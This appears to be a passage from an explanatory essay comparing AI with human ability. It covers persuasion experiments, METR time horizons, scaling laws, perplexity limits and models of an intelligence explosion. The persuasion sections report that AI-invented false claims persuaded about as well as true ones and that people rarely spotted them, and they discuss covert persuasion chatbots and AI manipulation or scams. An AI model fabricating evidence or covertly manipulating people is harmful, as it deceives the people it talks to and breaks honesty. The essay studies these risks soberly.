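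In the fourth experiment, participants received a £1 bonus and could donate some of it to Save the Children. The canvassers, whose firm had raised more than £800,000 for the charity, increased the average donation by 6.6 pence compared with a neutral chat. The AI increased it by 21.3 pence, more than three times as much.

#### Why the AI won

Speed seems to explain most of the AI's lead. It wrote 294 words per reply in under a second, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When Hackenburg and colleagues made the AI write as briefly and slowly as the debaters, it did as well as the coached debaters. They also found that persuaders who made more factual claims changed more minds, whether they were people or AIs.

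Experiments on conspiracy theories also suggest that facts matter most. In *Just the Facts* (2026), an AI that offered relevant facts without trying to persuade lowered belief in a conspiracy theory by 11.6 points, compared with 3.8 points for an AI that tried to persuade without using facts.

Hackenburg and colleagues found that false claims were about as persuasive as accurate ones, and that participants could hardly tell when their partner was making things up. An AI that invented evidence could therefore be persuasive even when little real evidence supported its case.

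However, additional claims bring diminishing returns. The unrestricted AI made about 37 factual claims per conversation and the slowed one about 12, and their effects differed by 4.2 points. If the effect grows with the logarithm of the number of claims, which fits the experiments well, each doubling adds about 2.6 points. This is also consistent with *Just the Facts*, where cutting the number of claims by a third would have reduced the effect by only about 1.5 points, too little for that experiment to detect, and it found no difference.

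The unrestricted AI already wrote about 1,800 words in a typical 14-minute conversation. People read roughly 240 words a minute, so they could have read at most about twice as much, even without typing any replies. Supplying facts is the method that works best today, but an AI that only supplied more facts could therefore gain at most another two or three points in a conversation of that length, by a rough estimate. A superintelligence might also choose better arguments rather than more arguments.

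The same reasoning suggests that text favours the AI. In a spoken conversation, it can't deliver 300 words in a second, and a canvasser on a doorstep can also smile or speak in a local accent. Hackenburg and colleagues note that people may do better, or worse, face to face. They also tested only strangers, and a friend or family doctor might be more convincing than a stranger or the AI.

#### How long the effect lasts

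Most of the persuasive effect faded within months. When 2,782 of the participants rated their views again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 to 0.4, which was too small to distinguish from zero. The AI's lead had shrunk to 1.5 points but was still detectable. The fourth experiment had no detectable effect on a new donation about four and a half months later.

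Earlier follow-ups were shorter. Vanguard's *AI chatbots can influence voters* (2025) reports that about half of the effect remained after a month in Britain and a third in the United States. Together these figures suggest that the effect of a single conversation fades over several months. A persuader who wanted a lasting change would have to repeat the conversation, and nobody has shown yet whether the effects of repeated conversations add up.

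### When people aren't paid to listen

*Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) describes an experiment much closer to ordinary chatbot use. The researchers randomly divided 3,160 people into three groups. One group spent eight weeks with a chatbot that quietly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the topic came up. The second used a normal chatbot, and the third did too, but then had one openly persuasive conversation.

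Eight weeks of covert argument moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, or about one percentage point on a yes-or-no question about the policy. The single open conversation moved it by 0.36 standard deviations, or 21 percentage points. These percentage points can't be compared directly with the points in the previous experiments, which were averages on a 0-to-100 scale.

The covert chatbot could argue only when its users mentioned the policy, and most people rarely discuss economic policy with a chatbot. So the effect may have been small because the chatbot had few chances to argue, rather than because users resisted its arguments. A company that steered conversations towards the topic might have a larger effect, though its users would be more likely to notice.

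*Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) tested a notice that told people a chatbot was meant to persuade them and showed them its instructions. The notice reduced the chatbot's effect on all 60 policy questions in the experiment, by an estimated two points or more on each.

Political campaigns have had the same trouble getting people's attention. In two survey experiments with 19,145 people, Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, found that leading AI models were more persuasive than standard campaign adverts. But Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, mentions a campaign in the 2026 American midterm elections whose chatbots texted voters, and only 1.7% replied. Even if half of those who replied changed their minds, the campaign would have won over less than 1% of the voters it contacted,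 which would matter only in a close race.

Campaigns also spent at least $187 million on AI-generated adverts, more than 90% of it supporting Republicans, many of whom lost. Tadepalli takes this as a sign that AI persuasion doesn't work outside experiments. The election result is poor evidence for that, because voters had many other reasons to reject a candidate, and adverts don't test how well AI persuades people in conversation. Some were absurd. NHPR's *AI-generated political ads didn't sway voters but they're probably not going anywhere* (2026) describes one that showed Democrats in bronze armour plotting inside a Trojan horse. The low reply rate is much more informative, since a better argument can't persuade someone who never reads it.

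The limit on persuasion therefore depends mostly on human psychology. AI is already much more persuasive than the best human persuaders in text conversations that people have agreed to have. Its advantage is much smaller across a whole population, because people ignore most messages and gradually return to their old opinions. A more intelligent persuader might find ways to hold people's attention longer, for example by being useful or pleasant company every day, but these experiments didn't test that.

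#### Acting against one's own interest

*AI is Not Normal Technology*, a reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, counts their predictions about forecasting and persuasion among their "now-falsified or soon-to-be falsified" claims. This is too strong for forecasting, where AI has only matched humans. The persuasion experiments do contradict the reason behind their prediction about persuasion, because they showed that champion debaters are well short of the best possible performance. But that prediction covers only persuading people to act against their own interest. The experiments measured changes of opinion about policies, and people lose nothing by changing such an opinion.

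The donations come closer, since the participants gave up real money. Narayanan and Kapoor had already discussed a similar test, in which people could give a £20 bonus to charity. They pointed out that people often donate voluntarily, so such a test doesn't show whether AI could talk someone into doing something dangerous. Their objection applies even more to a £1 bonus.

Getting people to harm themselves would usually take deception as well as good arguments. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, distinguishes persuasion, which gives people reasons they can examine and reject, from manipulation, which deceives them. The finding that people can't recognise false claims suggests that AI could be good at manipulation too. But someone about to hand over their savings has more reason to check a claim than someone filling in a survey. Researchers can't ethically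 test this with real savings, so the best evidence may have to come from fraud cases, where investigators can compare how much money human and AI scammers take from similar victims.

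## Is progress slowing, and how can the gap be measured?

Chess ratings, mathematical proofs and shifts of opinion each measure one skill. To tell whether AI as a whole is levelling off, researchers need a scale that covers many kinds of work and has no maximum score. The most widely cited attempt, from the non-profit evaluator METR, compares AI systems with people by the length of the tasks they can complete. By late 2026 this scale showed no slowdown, but AI was improving much more clearly in work that a computer can check than in work that depends on judgement.

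### How METR measures a time horizon

An AI's 50% time horizon is the length of task it has an even chance of completing, measured by the time a human expert needs. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the method.

1. METR pays professionals to do tasks in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and averages the times of those who succeed.
2. An AI attempts each task six times. A program scores the attempts, and people check for cheating.
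3. METR fits a curve for the AI's chance of success *p* on a task that takes people a time *t*.

The curve has the form

*p* = 1/(1 + (*t*/*h*)^*β*)

When *t* equals *h*, *p* is one half, so *h* is the time horizon. The number *β* sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer.

Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model from early 2026, had a 50% horizon of at least 16 hours. Ramez Naam reports in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that its 80% horizon was only about four hours. If *h* is 16 hours, both figures fit a curve with a *β* of 1, on which the model would reach 99% success only on tasks of about ten minutes or less.

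The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus makes a similar point in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, objecting that 50% is a low bar and that the tasks cover only software work. Both objections are fair. A 16-hour horizon doesn't mean an AI can do most things a person does in 16 hours. It also doesn't mean the AI works for 16 hours, since it usually finishes several times faster than a person.

In the table, the last row comes from Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* and the others from METR (2026). The range shows the statistical uncertainty.

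| Model | Released | 50% time horizon | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour | 32 to 106 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours | 2 to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | early 2026 | at least 16 hours | 8.5 to 55 hours |

In METR's data up to January 2026, horizons doubled every 196 days from 2019, every 131 days from 2023 and every 89 days from 2024. Part of that acceleration depends on which tasks METR includes. On its older, smaller set of tasks, horizons have doubled every 109 days since 2024, which is still a tenfold increase per year.

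The longest horizons are the least certain. The January collection has 31 tasks that take people eight hours or more, but METR had timed people on only five of them and estimated the times for the rest. METR (2026) also corrected a modelling mistake in March, and the correction lowered the estimated horizons of recent models by up to 20%.

The choice of human comparison can matter even more. *Claude now has a horizon of 444 billion minutes(!)* defines the horizon differently, as the task length at which an AI's success rate falls to that of METR's human testers. Claude Opus 4.5 did about as well as the testers, so their success curves met only at 444 billion minutes, or about 844,000 years. If better-motivated testers had done twice as well on the longest tasks, the horizon would have been 36 minutes.

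METR added much longer and more open-ended tasks in November 2026. It published the results as *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), whose full title adds that the capabilities "are getting harder to measure". Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that progress was still exponential on tasks with checkable answers. Naam mentions an estimate by Benjamin Todd, founder of the organisation 80,000 Hours, that the best available models could now complete tasks of 30 to 40 hours. Todd did not measure this but extrapolated it from Anthropic's own capability index.

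### An S-curve that models soon outgrew

Many things that grow exponentially at first later level off, so their growth traces an S. In February 2026, Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, argued that METR's data fitted such a curve at least as well as an exponential. Written in terms of the date *d*, their curve is

*h* = *γ*/(1 + e^(−*k*(*d* − *d*₀)))

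Growth is fastest at the turning point *d*₀, estimated to be 6 June 2025, when the horizon reaches half its final value *γ*. The best models around that date had horizons of about 100 minutes, so the curve would level off at about 200 minutes.

Later models passed that level within months. On the same older tasks, METR estimated Claude Opus 4.5's horizon at 289 minutes, though the range included 200 minutes. Understanding AI gives a range of 5 to 66 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, which METR added in February 2026. METR's newer tasks do produce longer horizons, and GPT-5's rose by 55% when METR switched to them. But raising the plateau by the same 55% puts it at about five hours, and the low end of the range for Claude Mythos Preview is 8.5 hours, so a plateau at the level this curve implies is no longer plausible.

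Ge and colleagues' curve failed partly because they minimised the squared error in minutes, so a ten-minute error counted the same for a model with a horizon of a few seconds as for one with a horizon of three hours. A few models from 2025 therefore determined most of the curve's shape. METR fits the logarithm of the horizon, which gives every doubling equal weight. METR doesn't fit S-curves because, until growth slows, tiny changes in the data can shift the predicted plateau enormously.

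Ge and colleagues said that they wanted to show how fragile the forecasts were, and that continued exponential growth was also plausible. They also offered a model that multiplies two S-curves, one for the basic language model and one for reasoning, the ability to work through a problem in many written steps before answering. In 2024, OpenAI's o1 became the first major model trained specifically for reasoning. In their fit, the basic models passed their turning point in November 2024, and reasoning would pass its own in June 2026.

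This version is harder to test because its forecast stays close to METR's exponential until July 2026. METR reported exponential progress in November, which is evidence against it, at least for tasks with checkable answers. But the idea behind it is sound. Ge and colleagues proved that a product of S-curves can keep growing rapidly while each technique levels off, provided new techniques keep arriving. Someone who extrapolates the trend therefore assumes another breakthrough will come, which past data can't guarantee.

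Broader measures also show progress accelerating. Epoch AI found that its Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score, rose almost twice as fast in the two years to late 2025 as in the two years before. In a second analysis, Epoch AI found acceleration in three of four measures, mostly in programming and mathematics.

### What the next gain costs

Progress could still slow because each improvement needs far more compute than the last. In 2020 the physicist Jared Kaplan and colleagues described this with scaling laws, formulas that relate a language model's error in predicting text to the resources used in training it. A typical scaling law looks like this, where *L* is the error, or "loss", *C* is the compute and *C*₀ is a constant:

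*L* = (*C*₀/*C*)^0.05

Each tenfold increase in compute lowers the remaining loss by 11%. Halving the loss therefore requires 2²⁰ times as much compute, or about a million times. With effective compute growing tenfold a year, that takes six years.

A given drop in loss doesn't produce a fixed gain in ability. An 11% improvement could mean slightly smoother sentences or the difference between failing and passing a chemistry exam. Genewein and colleagues note that scaling laws have predicted results well over limited ranges, but that simple ones sometimes fail.

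So far, the supply of compute has kept up. The compute used in the largest training runs has grown about fourfold a year for a decade. Better algorithms have also reduced the compute needed to match AlexNet, a 2012 image-recognition program, by about threefold a year, mostly through many small improvements.

Growth in spending is the factor least likely to continue. Spending has grown about 2.5-fold a year, and at that rate a budget of $1 billion would become almost $10 trillion within ten years, about a third of what the United States produces in a year. If spending stopped growing but chips and algorithms kept improving at their usual pace, effective compute would still grow about 4.5-fold a year instead of 11-fold. Horizons that now double every four months would double about every six and a half months, if they depended only on effective compute. This estimate is probably optimistic,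 because researchers also need growing amounts of compute to discover better algorithms.

Progress may also slow because of limits on scaling reinforcement learning, the training against checkable answers that helped AI surpass its human examples in mathematics. While reinforcement learning used only a small share of companies' compute, they could increase it much faster than their total compute. Once it uses a large share, it can grow only as fast as the total. For this reason, *METR Time Horizons*, a post from early 2026, predicted that the tenfold yearly growth in horizons would slow in 2026 or 2027. METR's November results show no sign of this yet, but the reasoning is still sound.

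Training text is also limited. Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the usable stock of public human writing was roughly 300 trillion tokens, and that developers would use all of it between 2026 and 2032. AI-generated data can replace it mainly where the results can be checked, so a shortage of human text might slow AI's progress in history or law more than in programming.

Evidence from inside a company is rare. In 2026, METR spent almost three months examining Anthropic's internal data. It saw no sign that algorithms, compute or data would seriously hold back Anthropic's progress over the following 12 months, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), but it had little confidence in this conclusion. Readers can't easily check it because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D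 Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

Even if the best models stopped improving, today's abilities would become much cheaper. Genewein and colleagues estimate that the computing cost of a fixed AI workload falls at least fourfold a year, even without larger budgets. At a fourfold annual drop, work that costs $1 billion in compute today would cost about $250,000 in six years and less than $1,000 in ten.

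### Why scores flatten when ability doesn't

A test can stop showing progress because AI already answers nearly all of its questions correctly. MMLU, a multiple-choice exam from 2020, covers dozens of school and university subjects. GPT-3 scored 43.9%, GPT-4 scored 86.4% in 2023, and GPT-4.1 scored 90.2% in 2025. Understanding AI explains that a score much above 93% is impossible without cheating, because about 6.5% of the questions contain errors. Companies have since stopped reporting MMLU results.

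Percentage scores flatten even when the test itself has no errors. On METR's curve with *β* equal to 1, an AI's success rate on one-hour tasks rises from 50% to 67, 80, 89, 94 and 97% as its time horizon doubles from 1 hour to 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32 hours. The first doubling adds 17 percentage points and the last only 3, although the AI has improved by the same factor each time. A saturated test is therefore not evidence that ability has plateaued, just as frequent draws between chess programs don't prove that the programs have stopped improving.

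Progress is visible again on a harder test, the Remote Labor Index, which Mazeika and colleagues introduced in October 2025. They gave AI agents real freelance projects and counted how often the result was at least as good as a human professional's. The best agent succeeded on 2.5% of projects. In November 2026, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2. That is a large improvement in 13 months, but the professional's work was still better on most projects.

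### Mistakes on easy questions

Average scores also hide how uneven AI is. For *Humanity's First Exam*, published in November 2026, Kelly and colleagues at Google built a set of 544 questions that people find easy, based on questions that some model had already got wrong. The five best of 18 models answered 96 to 98% correctly on a single try. When they also had to answer correctly on repeated tries and on close variants of a question, the average fell to 86%. Misread images caused 73% of the errors, and longer reasoning helped much less with images than with text. Kelly and colleagues argue that ordinary tests measure how well a model can do but not its floor, the level it can be relied on to reach.

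Unreliability matters most in long jobs. If an AI gets each of 100 steps right 97% of the time and never notices its mistakes, it gets every step right in only about 5% of attempts. To do longer jobs, AI will therefore probably need to catch its own errors, as people do.

Data from AI companies show the same unevenness in everyday work. In OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), agents completed 23% of research tasks lasting two to four hours in March 2026 and 46% in October. For tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13% to 35%. In one breakdown by type of work, agents succeeded at 79% of jobs that involved monitoring training runs but only 25% of those that involved writing code to run finished models.

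Naam draws a sceptical conclusion from such data. He calculates that AI handled tasks of only about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google with 80% success, whereas estimates based on METR's tasks implied horizons 33 and 41 times as long. He adds that OpenAI's 80% figure grew far more slowly between June and October than the forecasts had predicted.

METR's formula helps reconcile this with OpenAI's more optimistic numbers. Applying it to the success rates above gives a 50% horizon that grew from about 55 minutes in March to 2 hours and 20 minutes in October, doubling roughly every five months. The 80% horizon grew only from about 13 minutes to 17. The calculation is rough because it uses just two groups of tasks and extends the curve to shorter ones, but it suggests that the agents became much better at long tasks without becoming much more reliable at short ones.

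Part of the difference from METR's horizons comes from which humans the AI is compared with. METR times people who are new to a task, while OpenAI's estimates are for researchers who know the project, who Naam says may be up to ten times as fast. That could account for most of the gap at 50% success, but not for the 33-fold gap at 80%.

AI also does worse where no program can score the answer. For its November update, METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of the designs useful. Models also fell short of people at judging philosophical arguments. Newsroom America reports that newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 had nevertheless risen within a year from clearly below METR's bar for test design to about level with it. Epoch AI tried six models on tasks from its own daily work, and Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reports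 that none met the standard Epoch expects of employees. These are small tests, and the graders knew the work unusually well. Still, they show that an AI can prove theorems no mathematician had been able to prove and, in the same month, do worse than an ordinary employee at everyday work.

### How a measure can reach infinity

Some measures can rise without limit while ability barely changes. Ord's example is the average time between failures, which engineers use to describe a machine's reliability. An AI that gets a share *p* of its tasks right fails on average once in every 1/(1 − *p*) tasks. That is one failure in 10 tasks at 90% correct, one in 100 at 99%, and one in 1,000 at 99.9%. As *p* approaches 100%, the average number of tasks between failures goes to infinity, even though going from 99.9% to 100% adds only a tenth of a percentage point.

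Ord points out that METR's time horizon behaves somewhat like this. An AI with an infinite horizon could do the kinds of task in METR's collection, at any length, with perfect reliability. It might still be poor at learning from a few examples or having original ideas. METR's scale also couldn't distinguish it from an AI that could solve much harder problems or do the same work with far less compute.

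This weakens any argument that rapid growth in the horizon means rapid growth in intelligence. The growth still matters, because a worker who never fails at long software projects is far more useful than one who fails at half of them. Whether the growth counts as exponential also depends on the scale, as with chess ratings.

METR has also tried measuring the gap in dollars. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes the "expenditure horizon", the budget at which an AI and a person achieve the same improvement. Below that budget, the AI achieves more for the money. METR tried the metric on a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible, where it estimated that people spent about $2,500 per 1% gain in speed. The horizons of six AI models ranged from $0 to $3,300. The method includes the cost of experiments, which a time horizon leaves out. But the expenditure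 horizon too would become infinite once an AI was slightly cheaper than people at every budget, so it can show when AI overtakes people but not by how much.

### OpenAI's proposal to limit AI by perplexity

The choice of measure became a political question on 30 November 2026, when Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. The limits would change over time, and a company would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each one. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, they also said they would rather never build superintelligence than give up human control. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested perplexity as the measure.

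Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text it hasn't seen. The model gives each next token a probability, and testers record the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. For *n* tokens with the probabilities *p*₁ to *p*ₙ, the perplexity is

(*p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*ₙ)^(−1/*n*)

Suppose a model gives the three tokens in a text probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8. Their product is 1/64, and the cube root of 64 is 4, so the model's perplexity on this text is 4. Its average uncertainty is the same as if it were choosing among four equally likely tokens each time. A better model might give the tokens probabilities of 1/2, 1/2 and 1/4, for a perplexity of about 2.5. The loss in the scaling laws is the logarithm of perplexity.

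The measure is useful because it gives one number for a whole model, and testers can use newly written text that nobody could have trained on. It also accounts for better algorithms, which a limit on compute alone would not.

Its main weakness is that it covers only pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* points out that, in OpenAI's published figures for its own models, pretraining hardly improved in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. In that period, METR's time horizon rose about sixtyfold, from 3.5 minutes for GPT-4 to 214 minutes for GPT-5. Nearly all of that progress came from later stages of training, especially training in reasoning. Pretraining began to improve again with GPT-5.3, so a technique that seems to have levelled off may advance again. Ord suspects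 that the way OpenAI measured perplexity may have distorted the shape of the curve. Mowshowitz doubts this, but OpenAI admits that it had little unseen text to test on.

Comparing different companies' models is also difficult because they divide text into tokens differently. Two models that both give a passage a probability of 1/4,096 predict it equally well, but if one divides it into six tokens and the other into four, their perplexities are 4 and 8. Calculating perplexity per character would fix this, though companies would still have to agree on which texts to use.

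The perplexity scale also has no mark for human level, so it can't by itself show whether AI is nearing a limit defined by human ability. Eliezer Yudkowsky remarked that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which perplexity. Perplexity can only fall so far, because even a perfect predictor couldn't know every name or number a writer will choose. Near that minimum, a very small improvement might reflect a large gain in understanding, or almost none.

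Kaplan, now at Anthropic, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He published Anthropic's perplexity figures and offered to collaborate, but argued that the measure misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game. He also expects that a limit on perplexity would push companies towards more reinforcement learning. OpenAI's history supports the first and last objections. A company at the limit could leave its pretraining unchanged and keep improving its models through later training, as OpenAI did for most of the time between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2.

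## AI that improves AI

I. J. Good's argument about machines that design better machines leaves open how large each improvement would be. A more capable AI is better at AI research, but it may also be harder to improve. If the first effect is stronger, there could be an intelligence explosion, in which AI that improves AI makes progress accelerate rapidly. Economists have a standard model for this kind of question, and the best estimates put AI research close to the line between speeding up and slowing down.

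### A model of AI research

Let *A* stand for the efficiency of AI software, the amount of useful work it does per chip. When *A* doubles, the same data centre can do the work of twice as many AI researchers. The economist Charles Jones published the basic equation in 1995 to describe technological progress in general, and Ord and several others have applied it to AI. It gives the rate *g* at which *A* grows:

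*g* = *δR*^*λ*/*A*^*β*

*R* is research effort, such as the number of researchers, and *δ* is a constant that sets the overall pace. How progress changes over time depends on the other two numbers.

- *λ* (lambda) allows for duplicated effort. If it is 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. If it is 0.5, they are only 1.4 times as fast, because they often try the same things or wait for one another.
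- *β* (beta) measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. If it is 0.5, each doubling of *A* makes a team of fixed size 1.4 times slower at achieving the next one.

As long as people do all the research, *R* doesn't depend on *A*, and a team of fixed size improves the software by a smaller percentage every year. If AI does the research instead, the research effort is the number of chips *C* multiplied by the efficiency of the software that runs on them, so *R* = *CA*. Putting this into the equation gives

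*g* = *δC*^*λ* *A*^(*λ*−*β*)

If the number of chips stays fixed, only *A* can change. As the software improves, its growth rate rises if *λ* is larger than *β* and falls if *λ* is smaller. The table shows one example of each, and one where the two are equal, assuming the first doubling of efficiency takes a year.

| *λ* | *β* | Second doubling | Ten doublings, or a thousandfold gain |
|---|---|---|---|
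| 0.75 | 0.5 | 10 months | 5 years |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 12 months | 10 years |
| 0.5 | 0.75 | 14 months | 25 years |

In the first case, each doubling takes 16% less time than the one before. Infinitely many doublings would take only 6.3 years in total, so the equation predicts infinite efficiency by then. Ord doubts that anyone in the field expects this, because the equation would stop matching reality first. It could still describe a long stretch of rapid growth before that point.

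He also notes that this is a model of a "labour explosion", in which the number of AIs as good as a human researcher keeps growing but the AIs don't get any cleverer. He regards the model as something of a lower bound, because the AIs could also work on improving their own intelligence. But the model assumes that AI can already do a researcher's whole job, so it is too optimistic for any AI that can't.

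### Estimates of the returns

Nobody can measure *λ* and *β* separately with any confidence, but their ratio is easier to estimate. Over the past few years, research effort and efficiency have both grown at fairly steady rates. In the model, this is possible only if the gains from more researchers cancelled out the growing difficulty of finding ideas. The ratio *λ*/*β* then equals the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort, which is the number of times efficiency doubles for each doubling of research effort. Progress accelerates if this ratio is above 1.

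Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, estimates that AI software efficiency doubles about 1.33 times a year and the staff of leading AI companies doubles about 1.24 times, a ratio of 1.07. The table compares this ratio with the earlier estimates he lists.

| Type of software | Best estimate | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Chess programs | 0.83 | 0.53 to 1.12 |
| Language models (Tadepalli) | 1.07 | 0.45 to 2.52 |
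| Image recognition | 1.2 | 0.4 to 3.6 |
| Image recognition, second estimate | 1.26 | 0.73 to 2.09 |
| Language models, second estimate | 1.89 | 1.07 to 3.21 |

Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson looked at several fields together and gave a range of 1 to 4. Most of the best estimates are above 1, but four of the five ranges in the table run from below 1 to above it.

The data is weakest on how fast efficiency grows. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a post from February 2026, compares three popular estimates that the computation needed for a given result halves every six to eight months. The estimates agree less than they seem to, because one is about training models, one is a guess by Dario Amodei, and one is based on the prices of running openly available models.

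A fourth figure for the ratio, about 0.1, is far too low for an explosion. Researchers retrained old designs with and without particular innovations, and accounted for a nearly 7,000-fold gain in efficiency between 2012 and 2023. All but a factor of 2.6 came from innovations whose benefit depends on how large the computer is. The figure of 0.1 counts only that remaining factor, which amounts to efficiency growth of about 9% a year. This is probably too pessimistic, since a new design that works best on large computers would also help a company that already has them. Still, it is a serious problem for predictions of what AI could do with a fixed number of chips when they are based on a decade of growing computers.

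### Why one condition may not be enough

In the simple model, enough copies of a weak AI can replace a strong one. Tadepalli finds this implausible because it would mean that enough first-year computer science students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. Tadepalli therefore separates efficiency from capability, defined as the share *α* of research tasks that AI can do at all.

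People have to do the remaining tasks, and these limit the whole project. Even with unlimited AI labour, research output can't exceed what people would achieve on their own multiplied by

1/(1 − *α*)^(1/(1−*σ*))

*σ* (sigma) measures how well extra work on one task can make up for too little work on another. When *σ* is 0, extra work can't make up for it at all, and an AI that does half the tasks can at most double output, because all the people move to the other half. With Tadepalli's main value of 0.61, the same AI could raise output about sixfold, and an AI that did nine tenths of the tasks could raise it 366-fold.

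Progress in capability alone isn't enough either. If AI learned to do more tasks without becoming more efficient, the same chips would have to cover all of them. An explosion therefore requires two conditions:

*λ* > *β* and *λμ*/(1 − *σ*) > *β*

Here *μ* (mu) measures how quickly the share of tasks only people can do shrinks as efficiency rises. In the accelerating case above, with *λ* at 0.75 and *β* at 0.5, that share would have to fall by at least 16% with each doubling of efficiency. If it fell more slowly, human work would eventually hold back progress, however cheap AI labour became.

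To estimate capability, Tadepalli uses METR's time horizons, the lengths of task that AI completes half the time.

1. Since 2023, time horizons have doubled every 131 days.
2. Better software accounts for about 46% of this growth, and larger computers for the rest.
3. Judging by how the lengths of METR's tasks are spread, each doubling of the horizon automates about 60% of the work that people still have to do.

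The estimated returns for capability are 3.45, with a range of 0.60 to 8.22, and they also have to be above 1. Efficiency, at 1.07, is therefore the more likely obstacle. Tadepalli drew 200,000 random combinations of values from the plausible ranges. Both conditions held in 49% of them, only the capability condition in 37%, only the efficiency condition in 7%, and neither in 7%. He warns that the 49% is not the probability of an explosion, because it depends on the ranges he chose. Knowing the true growth rate of efficiency would remove 45% of the uncertainty, more than knowing everything else combined.

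The separation improves on the simple model, but the capability estimate is probably too high. The estimate assumes that AI can do every task shorter than its time horizon, and that research consists of tasks like METR's. But OpenAI's agents do much better at some kinds of research work than at others, so a task's length is a poor guide to whether AI can do it.

The model could also be too pessimistic. An AI far better than people at choosing research directions might transform the whole field, but in the model it would count only as a more efficient worker on that task. The model also always leaves some research tasks to people, however few, so AI never takes over completely.

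### How long each round of improvement takes

The equations so far assume that each improvement takes effect immediately. But someone has to design, train and deploy the next AI before it can contribute. Ord calls the time this takes the generation time, and shows that it matters more than the size of each improvement.

Suppose each round of improvement takes three months and adds the square of the AI's current ability. Starting from 2, ability rises to 6, then 42, then 1,806, then more than three million within a year. Without the delay between rounds, the standard equation would predict infinite ability in finite time. With three-month rounds, ability grows extraordinarily fast but stays finite, because there are only 40 rounds in ten years and each adds a finite amount.

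To reach infinity by a certain date, the AI would need to complete infinitely many rounds of improvement before then, so the time each round takes would have to shrink towards zero quickly enough. If the first round takes a year and each later round takes half as long as the one before, all of them together take two years. But if the rounds take a year, half a year, a third of a year, a quarter of a year and so on, the total grows without limit. The improvements don't have to get larger, as long as ability can keep rising indefinitely.

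In 1985, the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff described how AI could speed up its own improvement. Suppose AI researchers run on computer chips and take two years to double the speed of those chips. They then work twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, and the one after that six months. If this continued, their speed would become infinite after four years. But somebody has to manufacture each generation of chips, and that always takes some time.

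Ord thinks it very unlikely that AI could indefinitely shorten the time it takes to produce each new generation. An AI can already take just seconds to rewrite the program that gives it its instructions and tools, but this soon stops helping if the model itself stays the same. Improving the methods used in the first stage of training takes months, and developing a successor to today's most advanced chipmaking machines might take decades.

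He therefore considers the following course plausible.

1. People do the research, and AI improves exponentially at the pace they can manage.
2. AI takes over more of the work, and each round gets shorter. Growth is now faster than exponential.
3. The rounds can't get any shorter. Growth is exponential again, but at the speed of machines.
4. AI approaches one of the ceilings, and progress levels off.

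For example, suppose each round doubles the AI's efficiency, the first round takes 12 months, and each later one takes 30% less time than the one before. If rounds could keep getting shorter without limit, efficiency would become infinite after 40 months. If no round could take less than a month, efficiency would grow only about a thousandfold in that time. It would then double every month, or grow about 4,000-fold a year, until it neared a ceiling.

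This makes literally infinite growth much less plausible, but that is weak reassurance, because even a constant tenfold speed-up would bring a decade of AI progress every year. Measurements may also give little warning, because the outcome depends on how far the generation time can fall, which no one can infer from current growth rates. If AI improved by 10% one month, 20% the next and 30% the month after, that would show progress was accelerating, but not how long it would continue.

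### The case against an explosion

In *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024), one of the most thorough sceptical treatments, the philosopher David Thorstad argues that people who expect AI to improve itself until it is vastly more intelligent than humans rely on growth assumptions they haven't justified. His reasons are that good ideas get harder to find, a single slow step can hold up the whole process, physical resources are limited, and exponential increases in computing power have often brought only steady gains in performance. Genewein and colleagues, who think AI progress might well accelerate, cite him when they concede that expecting such growth to last is a strong assumption.

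The first objection, that ideas get harder to find, is true but not decisive. The standard example is from a study by the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues, who found that doubling the density of computer chips now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. But an 18-fold increase is just over four doublings of effort, and chip density doubled roughly 20 times in the same period. Each doubling of research effort therefore produced about five doublings of density, far more than an explosion requires, so ideas can get much harder to find but still too slowly to stop progress from accelerating.

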